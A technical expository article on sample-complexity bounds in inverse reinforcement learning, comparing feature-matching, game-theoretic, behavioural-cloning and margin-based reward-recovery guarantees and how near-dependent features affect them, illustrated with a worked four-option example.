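# Sample-complexity bounds for inverse reinforcement learning and their dependence on feature conditioning

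## Inverse reinforcement learning, reward features and sample bounds

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function an agent is optimizing from its observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, a numerical score for what happens, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. Ng and Russell (2000) first formalized the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to use it to teach machines skills by demonstration and to work out what natural systems are optimizing.

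Economists study much the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the two fields together in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is for Google Maps, whose developers used 110 million trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. The function reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

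In route choice, the shorter of two routes is usually also the faster one, so distance and time are nearly dependent features. A driver who keeps taking the shorter route may care about distance, time, or some mix of the two, and a record of such trips hardly separates these cases. Only the rare trips on which the longer route is faster help much. How many more trips an observer needs as a result depends a good deal on what the observer wants to learn and on what counts as data.

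### The decision problem

Nearly all of the theory models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action.

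A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. There are two common ways to add up the rewards along it. With a horizon H, the process stops after H steps and the total is the sum of the rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the process never stops, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ before it is added. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total.

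Discounting makes distant rewards negligible, so an observer can cut a trajectory short. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give a cut-off of log(ε(1−γ))/log γ steps, which changes the discounted total by at most ε when rewards have size at most 1. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the cut-off is 44 steps.

The reward needs some structure, or there would be far too much to learn. Abbeel and Ng assume it is linear, R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s), or w·φ(s) for short. The designer picks the features φ in advance, and the algorithm learns the weights w. In their highway driving example, a driver trades off safe following distance, speed, a preferred lane and other factors, and could not easily write the trade-off down. The designer would instead supply features such as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane. Features can also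 depend on the action without added difficulty.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the vector sum of the features along a trajectory its feature return. The sum is discounted if the problem has a discount. The average feature return under a policy π is the feature expectation μ(π). Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected total reward of π is w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectation have the same expected total reward for every choice of weights w. An observer can estimate the feature expectation of the expert, the agent being observed, by averaging the feature returns of the observed trajectories.

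### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Even complete knowledge of the expert's policy does not determine the reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) mentions the simplest example, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as does adding the same constant to every step if all trajectories have the same length.

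A less obvious change is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs: the first step contributes γΦ(s₁), the next contributes −γΦ(s₁), and so on down the line, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent has no control over its starting state, so its ranking of policies stays as it was. (A constant Φ reproduces the case of adding a constant.)

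Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with each kind of expert's behaviour. If the expert always acts optimally, its behaviour fits every reward that keeps the same actions optimal, which is a wider class than scaling and shaping produce. The behaviour of a soft-optimal expert, who picks better actions more often but not always, fits fewer rewards. The frequency of its mistakes shows how much better one action is than another, which fixes the scale of the reward if the observer knows how noisy the expert is. The rewards that still fit differ only by shaping and by changes that average out over the random next state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that demonstrations under two different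 discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can narrow the set further.

These results all describe the limit of infinite data. Sample-complexity bounds address how much data a learner needs to get near that limit.

### What a sample-complexity bound states

A sample-complexity bound relates the number of samples n to an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. An upper bound typically guarantees that, with n samples, a particular algorithm's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Such guarantees are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

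By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent samples are enough to estimate the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 185 samples. Halving ε raises the number to 738, while cutting δ tenfold instead raises it only to 300. Many IRL bounds share this pattern, in which improving accuracy takes many more extra samples than improving confidence.

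A lower bound gives a number of samples below which every algorithm fails on at least some problem. Authors often state upper and lower bounds only up to constant factors, for example writing O(1/n) for an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Omitting the constant is harmless when it is 2 or 8, but less so when it depends on the features and could be 100 or 10,000. Near-dependence among the features usually causes problems by making this constant large.

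Bounds also differ in what they count as a sample. Abbeel and Ng count expert trajectories. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, counts single steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The data contain no rewards, which makes the problem an inverse one. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count queries to a generative model. This is a simulator that accepts any state, action and time step, including ones the expert would never reach, and returns a next state and an action drawn from the expert's policy.

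One trajectory of H steps contains H state–action pairs, so a count of trajectories would differ from a count of pairs even if both measured the same thing. Often the samples also serve different purposes, which makes the counts barely comparable. Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner can already compute an optimal policy for any reward it proposes, so it needs samples only to find out what the expert does. Metelli and colleagues point out that this assumption leaves out the samples needed to learn how the environment works. They assume nearly the opposite in their own main theorems, where the learner knows the expert's policy and uses samples to estimate the transition probabilities.

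### Four targets

Theorems also promise different things, and four targets recur.

The most practical criterion is performance. The learner must produce a policy π̂ whose value is at most ε below that of the expert's policy π_E, under weights w that the learner never sees. Formally, w·μ(π̂) ≥ w·μ(π_E) − ε. Abbeel and Ng prove a guarantee of this kind and state that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward.

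A learner may instead look for one reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for finitely many states and actions. The all-zero reward makes every policy optimal, so a useful theorem needs a condition that excludes it. They assume that some reward makes every other action worse than the expert's by at least a margin β. Even under this condition, a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal can be quite different from the expert's actual reward.

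Recovering the true weights w is a stronger goal, with error measured as a distance between w and the estimate ŵ. A bound on this error makes sense only if only one weight vector fits the expert's behaviour. This condition can be met when the expert is soft-optimal and the features are suitable, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove bounds for that case.

An algorithm can also estimate the whole feasible reward set rather than choose a single reward. This set contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal in the given environment. Metelli and colleagues require every reward in the estimated set to be close to some reward in the true set, and vice versa.

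The appropriate target depends on the use. Arora and Doshi argue against comparing rewards directly, because rewards that differ by a rescaling and a constant lead to the same optimal behaviour. They prefer to compare the learned policy's value with that of the expert's policy, which seems right for imitation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mainly want to find out what a person wants, which requires inferring the person's actual preferences and not just a policy that performs well. Reusing a learned reward in a new environment raises a similar problem, since two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the original environment may lead to different behaviour in the new one.

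### The four-option example

Theorems with such different targets can be compared on a small example. The example is not from the literature, and readers can check its arithmetic by hand.

An expert makes a single choice among four options. Each option has two features, with values (1, 1), (−1, −1), (q, −q) and (−q, q), where q is a number between 0 and 1. As an MDP this has one state, four actions and a horizon of 1. A trajectory is one choice, its feature return is the pair of features of the chosen option, and discounting plays no part. For weights (w₁, w₂), the rewards are:

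| Option's features | Reward | q = 0.1, weights (1, 0) | q = 0.1, weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | w₁ + w₂ | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −(w₁ + w₂) | −1 | −1 |
| (q, −q) | q(w₁ − w₂) | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| (−q, q) | −q(w₁ − w₂) | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The sum of the weights affects the rewards at full strength, while their difference is first multiplied by q. Weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe agents who care about entirely different things, yet at q = 0.1 no reward changes by more than 0.2 between them. Option (1, 1) is best in both cases, so an expert who always takes the best option behaves the same way with either set of weights.

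### Covariance, eigenvalues and weighted norms

Suppose the expert picks uniformly at random. Each feature then has mean 0, and its variance, the average squared distance from its mean, is (1 + 1 + q² + q²)/4 = (1 + q²)/2. The covariance of the two features is the average product of their deviations from the mean, (1 + 1 − q² − q²)/4 = (1 − q²)/2. The covariance matrix Σ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariance in the other two entries. At q = 1, the variances are 1, the covariance is 0, and the features are independent. At q = 0.1, the variances are 0.505 and the covariance is 0.495, so the correlation is 0.98.

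The matrix Σ gives the variance of any weighted sum of the features. For weights x = (x₁, x₂), the variance of x₁φ₁ + x₂φ₂ is xᵀΣx = x₁²Var(φ₁) + x₂²Var(φ₂) + 2x₁x₂Cov(φ₁, φ₂). Among all vectors x of length 1, the variance is largest in one direction and smallest at right angles to it. These two directions are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues.

In the example with q below 1, the variance is largest along the strong direction, (1, 1)/√2, in which both weights rise together. It equals 1 there whatever q is. Along the weak direction, (1, −1)/√2, one weight rises as the other falls, and the variance is q². These two variances are the eigenvalues, so the condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, is 1/q². It is 1 when q = 1 and 100 when q = 0.1.

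Σ depends on the expert's behaviour as well as on the features. An expert who always takes option (1, 1) shows no variation, so both eigenvalues are 0, even at q = 1. Uniform choice is only a convenient reference point. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bounds, for instance, involve the covariance of the feature return under the expert's policy.

Errors in estimated weights also have a strong and a weak part. Euclidean length counts both parts equally, while the weighted norm ‖x‖_A = √(xᵀAx) counts each direction of the error x according to a chosen matrix A. With A = Σ and q = 0.1, the error (0.3, 0.3) has a Euclidean length and a weighted norm both equal to 0.42. The error (0.3, −0.3) has the same Euclidean length, but its weighted norm is only 0.042. The squared weighted norm in this example equals the average squared mistake in the options' rewards, and increasing one weight slightly while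 decreasing the other by the same amount barely changes those rewards.

So the weights can be badly wrong even when the weighted norm of the error is small. At q = 0.1, an error with a weighted norm of 0.1 can have length 1 along the weak direction, as large as the weights in the table. Converting a bound on the squared weighted norm into one on the squared ordinary length requires dividing by the smallest eigenvalue, which here multiplies the bound by 100.

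### Exact and near dependence

When q = 0, two of the options become (0, 0), the two features are equal on every option, and the smallest eigenvalue is 0. Adding any number to w₁ and subtracting it from w₂ then changes no reward and hence no behaviour. An observer therefore cannot learn anything about the two weights beyond their sum, however many choices they record.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this for soft-optimal experts. Their result uses the curvature matrix, the second derivative of the learner's loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends in each direction of the weights. Two weight vectors produce the same distribution over trajectories exactly when their difference lies in a direction where this matrix has eigenvalue zero.

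For any q above 0, a soft-optimal expert's choices determine both weights in the limit of infinite data, but a smaller q requires more data. Suppose the expert picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward (a temperature of 1) and has weights (1, 0). An observer wants to rule out the weights (0.5, 0.5), which have the same sum. An expert with weights (0.5, 0.5) would take (q, −q) and (−q, q) equally often. When the expert with weights (1, 0) takes one of these two options, it is (q, −q) about 88% of the time at q = 1 but only 55% at q = 0.1. For the departure from an even split to reach two standard errors, the observer needs roughly 7 such choices at q = 1 and roughly 400 at q = 0.1. For weights that lie closer together, the ratio of these sample sizes approaches 1/q², or 100, which is again the condition number.

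## Matching the expert's performance

The factor of 100 comes from trying to tell two sets of weights apart. A learner that only has to perform as well as the expert does not need to tell them apart, and the sample sizes for matching the expert's performance do not depend on the condition number.

### The inequality behind the guarantee

With a linear reward, the values of the learner's policy π̂ and the expert's policy π_E differ by w·(μ(π̂) − μ(π_E)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

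|w·μ(π̂) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π̂) − μ(π_E)‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, which makes ‖w‖₂ at most 1 as well. Any policy whose feature expectation lies within ε of the expert's therefore performs within ε of the expert, whatever w is. The learner never has to work w out, so nothing in the argument divides by a small eigenvalue.

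In the four-option example, suppose an observer records 1,000 choices by an expert who picks uniformly at random. The standard error of each feature mean is the feature's standard deviation divided by the square root of 1,000, which is 0.032 at q = 1 and 0.022 at q = 0.1. Near dependence between the features does not make the estimates less accurate here. They improve slightly because two of the options are closer to the average at q = 0.1.

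Larger weights along the weak direction loosen the inequality without increasing the standard error of the expert's estimated total reward. At q = 0.1, an agent needs weights of length 10 along that direction for the difference between the features to matter to it as much as their sum matters to an agent with weights of length 1. This makes ‖w‖₂, and therefore the right-hand side, ten times larger. The standard error is √(wᵀΣw/n), which for those weights equals √(100 × 0.01/1,000) = 0.032, the same as for weights of length 1 along the strong direction.

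### Finding a policy that matches

It remains to find a policy with the right feature expectation. For a learner that already knows the environment, Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectation.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible lead. Call this lead t.
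3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the list with its feature expectation, and go back to step 2.

Geometrically, t is the distance from the expert's feature expectation to the nearest mixture of those on the list. A learner can carry out such a mixture by drawing one policy from the list at random before it starts and following it throughout. Once t ≤ ε, the nearest mixture meets the condition of the inequality. Alternatively, the designer can choose a policy by hand, which requires inspecting at most k + 1 of them, where k is the number of features.

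Step 2 is a quadratic program, the same one that trains a support vector machine. The paper's second version of the method, the projection algorithm, avoids it. This version keeps a single current point, draws a line from it to the newest feature expectations, and moves to the point on that line closest to the expert's feature expectations. The next w is the vector from this new point to the expert's.

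Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes w as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies tried so far, and each new policy as an attempt to be classified as the expert. A run on the four options shows that this is a good way to think about the weights.

Take q = 0.1 and an expert with weights (1, 0) and temperature 1. This expert picks (1, 1) 53% of the time, (−1, −1) 7%, (0.1, −0.1) 22% and (−0.1, 0.1) 18%, so its feature expectation is (0.465, 0.457). Suppose the learner knows this expectation exactly and starts with the policy that always takes (−1, −1). The weights that best separate the expert from this policy are (0.709, 0.705), and the best option under them is (1, 1). A mixture that takes (1, 1) 73% of the time and (−1, −1) otherwise has feature expectation (0.461, 0.461). This is 0.0056 from the expert's, so with ε = 0.01 the algorithm stops.

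Under the expert's true weights, the mixture earns 0.461 and the expert 0.465, so the guarantee holds comfortably. But the weights that produced the second policy are nearly equal, while the expert values only the first feature. The weights in use when the algorithm stops, (0.707, −0.707), are worse because they penalize the second feature. The mixture also never takes either of the two small options, whereas the expert takes one of them 39% of the time.

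With the same start at q = 1, the distance is still 0.54 after the first new policy, so the algorithm has to continue and account for the difference between the features. Near dependence between the features makes the problem easier for this target.

Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator for two minutes each, and the learned weights mostly look sensible. For instance, the style of hitting as many cars as possible led to a positive weight on collisions. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The learned weights were −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right, although the driver spent no time in either and had no stated preference between them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the method as a way to match the expert's performance even when the recovered reward is wrong.

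### How many iterations and how many trajectories

The iteration bound rests on a geometric fact. If some policy attains the expert's feature expectation, then the optimal policy for w reaches at least as far in the direction of w as the expert does. A line from the current point to the new policy must therefore pass closer to the expert. While the distance exceeds ε, each round shrinks it at least by the factor √k/√(k + (1−γ)²ε²). (The paper's lemma has a weaker factor, with k in place of √k, but the proof of the theorem uses this one.) The distance starts at no more than √k/(1−γ), and Abbeel and Ng conclude that the algorithm stops within

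O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1−γ)ε) ) )

iterations.

With rewards of size at most 1, the largest possible discounted total is 1/(1−γ), so (1−γ)ε is the error as a fraction of that maximum. The bound depends on γ only through this fraction, so changing γ has no effect if the percentage error is fixed. If ε is fixed instead, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the leading term 100 times larger.

The bound is very pessimistic. For the 15 features of the driving experiment and an error of 10% of the maximum, it is about 11,000 iterations. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 iterations, and the resulting controllers imitated all five driving styles.

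The count of expert trajectories matters more, since demonstrations are usually the expensive part. Abbeel and Ng show that

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

trajectories are enough for a performance within ε of the expert's, with probability at least 1 − δ. They give half of ε to the algorithm and half to sampling error. For the sampling half, they require every coordinate of the estimated feature expectation to be within ε/(2√k) of the truth, which keeps the Euclidean error below ε/2. Hoeffding's inequality gives the chance that one coordinate misses, and adding up these chances over the k features puts 2k inside the logarithm. The sum is valid whether or not the errors in different features are correlated, which is why near dependence does not appear. The k in front comes from the √k in the required accuracy.

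All this assumes that the reward is exactly linear in the features. If it is not, the loss in performance grows by at most an amount proportional to the largest error of the linear fit.

### A game against the reward

A learner that matches a poor expert also performs poorly. In the run above, the expert earns 0.465 when always taking (1, 1) would earn 1, and the learner falls short by a similar amount. Syed and Schapire (2007) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee makes the learner neither much worse nor much better than the expert.

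They recast the problem as a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a mixture of policies ψ, an opponent chooses the weights, and the learner's payoff is its lead over the expert:

v* = max over ψ, min over w, of w·μ(ψ) − w·μ(π_E).

The opponent's weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value v* stays the same if the opponent has to choose its weights first. The learner could then respond with an optimal policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert, so v* cannot be negative.

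However, v* can be positive. In the four-option run, always taking (1, 1) beats the expert by 0.535 on the first feature and 0.543 on the second, so v* = 0.535. The learner therefore earns at least 0.535 more than the expert under any weights the opponent may choose. At the true weights (1, 0), it earns the optimal reward of 1.

The improvement comes from assuming that more of each feature is never bad, not from the demonstrations. Syed and Schapire note that a designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature makes v* zero, and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert. When the signs are right, the gain can be large. In their driving simulator, one expert drove slowly, hit cars 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm reproduced those figures exactly, whereas the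 game-based learner drove at medium speed, hit no cars and stayed on the road.

The game has too many columns to list, one for every deterministic policy, so Syed and Schapire solve it with a multiplicative-weights algorithm. All features start with equal weight. In each round, the learner computes an optimal policy for the current weights and compares its feature expectation with the expert's. It then multiplies each feature's weight by a factor that is smaller the better the new policy does on that feature, so features on which the learner lags count more when it computes the next policy. After T rounds, the learner returns an equal mixture of the T policies. The required T grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

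The number of trajectories also falls:

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

Here ε′ is at most ε/3, and less if the learner's other computations are inexact. The factor k disappears because the weights add up to 1, so w·(μ(ψ) − μ(π_E)) is a weighted average of the errors in the separate features and cannot exceed the largest of them in absolute value. The learner therefore only needs to estimate each feature to a fixed accuracy, and extra features affect the bound only through the logarithm.

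For an error of 10% of the maximum and δ = 0.05, the two theorems ask for these numbers of trajectories:

| Features | 2004 bound | 2007 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 | 10,800 |
| 100 | 166,000 | 14,900 |
| 1,000 | 2,120,000 | 19,100 |

With fewer than nine features the older bound is actually the smaller one, because of the division by 3 in ε′.

Syed and Schapire believe, citing a communication from Abbeel, that the same analysis gives this saving for the projection algorithm too. This is easy to check in the case that Abbeel and Ng prove in full, where some mixture of policies attains the estimated feature expectations exactly. The algorithm's output is then within ε/2 of the estimate in every coordinate. With 2/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ) trajectories, the estimate is also within ε/2 of the truth in every coordinate. For 1,000 features, that means about 2,100 trajectories. The factor k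 therefore came from measuring the error by Euclidean length.

Knowledge of the environment is a much bigger assumption. Syed and Schapire sketch the case where the learner must also estimate the transition probabilities from the demonstrations. The bound on the number of trajectories then grows with the cube of the number of states, so having few features no longer keeps it small.

### The guarantee for a soft-optimal learner

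Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the guarantee to learners that add an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness whose size is the temperature τ. They take a finite horizon and allow continuous states and actions. Their learner picks the policy that minimizes its worst shortfall from the observed average feature return, over all weights of length at most W, minus the entropy bonus. Someone then judges the policy by a test reward, which the learner does not know but which must also have weights of length at most W. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall from the expert is at most

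τΔ_H + 2W · ( √(2 tr(Σ) ln(2/δ)/n) + 4F ln(2/δ)/n ).

Here F is the largest possible length of a feature return, and Δ_H is the largest difference in entropy between two policies. The trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the features' returns under the expert, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ. A small eigenvalue makes this sum smaller, so it helps. (The same paper's bounds on the weights themselves do need the smallest eigenvalue of the curvature matrix to be positive.)

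For the four options with a uniformly random expert, W = 1, 1,000 choices and δ = 0.05, the sampling part of the bound is 0.28 at q = 1 and 0.21 at q = 0.1. Δ_H is ln 4, or 1.39, so at temperature 1 the entropy part adds about half of the largest possible gap between two policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest either a temperature that shrinks like 1/√n, which preserves the overall rate, or a temperature of zero, which removes the entropy part.

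Unlike the earlier theorems, this one uses the variance of the expert's returns and not just their range, so a consistent expert needs fewer demonstrations. The bound still depends on the number of features, because with k features of equal variance, the trace is k times that variance. The factor k reappears because this theorem allows weights in any direction up to a given Euclidean length, while Syed and Schapire restrict the sum of the weights.

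### Comparison with behavioural cloning

If only performance matters, the learner can skip rewards and fit a policy directly to the observed states and actions. This method, behavioural cloning, does not require knowing the transition probabilities. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse the version that maximizes the likelihood of the expert's actions. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite class of policies Π, the learner's shortfall is at most 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, where R is the range of the total reward.

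This error shrinks like 1/n, so halving it takes twice the data, compared with four times for the feature-matching bounds. The bound also covers any reward with the given range, linear or not. For noisy experts, the error in general shrinks only like 1/√n. Feature conditioning does not matter here either. For policies that are log-linear in d features, Foster and colleagues obtain an error proportional to Rd/n, up to logarithmic factors, with no dependence on eigenvalues.

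The number of trajectories that cloning needs, according to its bound, grows with the complexity of the policy. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with four actions and 64 features that mark regions of the grid. There are 4 to the power 16,384 deterministic policies on this grid. For an error of 10% of the maximum, the cloning bound is about 1.8 million trajectories, compared with 14,000 for Syed and Schapire's. Cloning's faster rate gives it the smaller bound only for errors below about 0.08%. These are upper bounds, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it agrees with the experiment, in which Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the expert's performance with far fewer trajectories than a method that copied the expert's action in each familiar state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour similarly consider IRL preferable when a simple reward explains the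 expert but the policy is hard to write down, and cloning preferable when the policy itself has a simple form.

The guarantee from feature matching also requires the test reward to be in the assumed class. For example, no weights can express a reward of 1 for either small option and 0 otherwise. Under that reward, the expert earns 0.39 and the mixture from the four-option run earns 0. The guarantee can also fail if the environment changes, because feature expectations that match in one environment may not match in another.

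The advantage over cloning is clearest when actions are continuous, as in robotics. Foster and colleagues' argument applies only if the learner reproduces the expert's exact action most of the time, which is possible with a few discrete actions but not with a continuous range. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct pairs of systems, each with its own expert, that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. A learner that imitates well on the recorded states must therefore destabilize one of the two systems, where its small errors grow at every step. For learners that return smooth policies without memory, whose noise does not depend on the state, the worst-case error over H steps is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error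 on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound does not grow this way, as long as the test reward is in the class and the data determine the feature expectation well. But their learner knows the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues observe that any learner with this knowledge could avoid the problem by using only policies that keep the system stable. Their lower bound also applies to IRL methods that do not know the dynamics and cannot interact further with the environment, so the advantage comes from knowing the dynamics and not from inferring a reward.

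## Finding a reward under which the expert is optimal

The feature-matching guarantees assume known dynamics. Komanduru and Honorio instead assume a known expert policy and estimate the transition probabilities from sampled transitions, then look for a reward that makes the policy optimal. The learner can copy the expert without a reward, but a reward is useful because it may explain the policy or carry over to another environment.

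### Optimality as a set of inequalities

Suppose there are n states and k actions, and the reward depends only on the state, so it is a list R of n numbers. Komanduru and Honorio relabel the actions so that the expert takes action a₁ in every state. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and P_a(i) its row for state i. The state values under the expert's policy are then V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R.

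An agent that takes some other action a once in state i, and copies the expert from then on, loses γ(P_{a₁}(i) − P_a(i))V compared with the expert. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no such deviation is profitable, which means that

F_{ai} · R ≥ 0 for every state i and every action a other than a₁,

where F_{ai} = (P_{a₁}(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹.

Each F_{ai} has one entry per state, which is the expected discounted number of extra future visits to that state from taking a₁ instead of a. Seven states and seven actions give 42 of these inequalities, which come from Ng and Russell's 2000 paper.

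Komanduru and Honorio add a geometric picture. Plot each F_{ai} as a point in n-dimensional space. A reward R defines a hyperplane through the origin, and R fits the expert if no point lies on the negative side. Whether any reward fits depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex region that contains them all:

- If the origin is inside the hull, every hyperplane through it has points on both sides, and only the zero reward fits.
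- If the origin is on the boundary, some non-zero reward fits, but its hyperplane always passes through at least one of the points. The expert's action then ties with another action somewhere.
- If the origin is outside, infinitely many rewards fit even after rescaling, and some of them make the expert's action strictly best in every state.

As stated, the first case never occurs, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal and so satisfies all the inequalities in every problem. The classification works if it excludes constant rewards as well as the zero reward.

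In the boundary case, no finite number of samples is enough, because an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can push the origin to either side. In one example from Metelli and colleagues, rewards range from −1 to 1 and depend only on the state. Moving a single transition probability from just above one half to just below it shifts the set of fitting rewards by a distance of at least 1, however small the change. In another of their examples, which requires a fixed lead for the expert's action, a similar change leaves no fitting reward.

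A reward that is a weighted sum of features must satisfy a similar condition, with fewer parameters to adjust. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves a version for linear MDPs, in which features describe the transitions as well as the reward. If, at every time step, no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the other actions, only the zero reward makes the expert optimal. Because the same weights have to work in every state, a few features can easily fail to explain an expert who visits many states.

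### The margin and the smallest reward

To stay away from the boundary, Komanduru and Honorio assume that some reward R*, with entries whose absolute values add up to 1, satisfies

F_{ai} · R* ≥ β > 0 for every state i and every action a other than a₁.

The margin is the largest β for which this is possible. Apart from a factor γ, it is the smallest loss from deviating once, under the reward of unit size that makes this smallest loss as large as possible. If some action a has almost the same consequences as a₁ in even one state, the margin is tiny, because all the entries of that F_{ai} are close to zero and β cannot exceed the largest of them in absolute value.

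The learner computes an estimate F̂_{ai} from its samples and then solves a linear program:

minimize ‖R‖₁ subject to F̂_{ai} · R ≥ 1 for all i and all a other than a₁.

Here ‖R‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of R's entries. The 1 on the right excludes zero and constant rewards. Any other positive number would also work, since scaling R by a positive factor scales every lead by the same factor. The program is a form of support vector machine that separates the points F̂_{ai} from the origin.

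The proof that this works is short. Suppose no entry of any F̂_{ai} is off by more than ε.

1. Replacing F_{ai} with F̂_{ai} changes the lead of a reward R by at most ε‖R‖₁.
2. The reward R* has a true lead of at least β everywhere, so its estimated lead is at least β − ε. Dividing R* by β − ε therefore gives a reward that satisfies the program's constraints and has norm 1/(β − ε). The program's solution R̂ is the smallest reward that satisfies them, so ‖R̂‖₁ ≤ 1/(β − ε).
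3. The estimated lead of R̂ is at least 1. Its true lead is therefore at least 1 − ε/(β − ε), which is zero or more as long as ε ≤ β/2.

An error of at most β/2 thus makes the expert's policy optimal under R̂ in the real environment. At exactly β/2 the proof allows ties, while an error of at most β/3 guarantees a lead of one half. The argument also explains the choice of objective, because among rewards with the same estimated lead, the one with the smallest L1 norm is the least sensitive to errors in F̂.

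In practice nobody knows β in advance, but Komanduru and Honorio point out that the learner can check its answer afterwards, because the true lead of R̂ is at least 1 − ε‖R̂‖₁. If ‖R̂‖₁ is well below 1/ε, the reward is correct with high probability.

### The margin in the four-option example

The four-option example has a single state and no transitions to estimate, so the theorem does not cover it. We can still define the margin there by replacing the reward with weights and F_{ai} with differences between the options' features. The calculations that follow are an illustration and do not come from the papers.

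If an expert chooses (1, 1), the size-1 weights (½, ½) give that option a lead of 1 over each of the two small options and 2 over (−1, −1). No other weights of size 1 give a larger margin, because the leads over the two small options average w₁ + w₂, which is at most 1. The margin is therefore 1 for every q, so near dependence between the features does not affect it.

An expert who chooses (q, −q) is harder to explain. The best weights are (½, −½), which put the expert ahead of both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) by q. No weights can give a larger margin, because the two leads always average q(w₁ − w₂), which is at most q. The margin is therefore q, and reducing q from 1 to 0.1 multiplies 1/β² by 100.

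Suppose the learner knows which option the expert chooses but has to estimate each option's features from noisy measurements between −1 and 1. If the differences can be off by β/2, each feature can be off by β/4. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 measurements of each option are enough for this with 95% probability when β = 1, and about 18,500 are enough when β = 0.1.

With larger errors, the program can have no solution. At q = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in each feature can make the expert's option look like (0, 0). That point is halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so no weights rank it above both.

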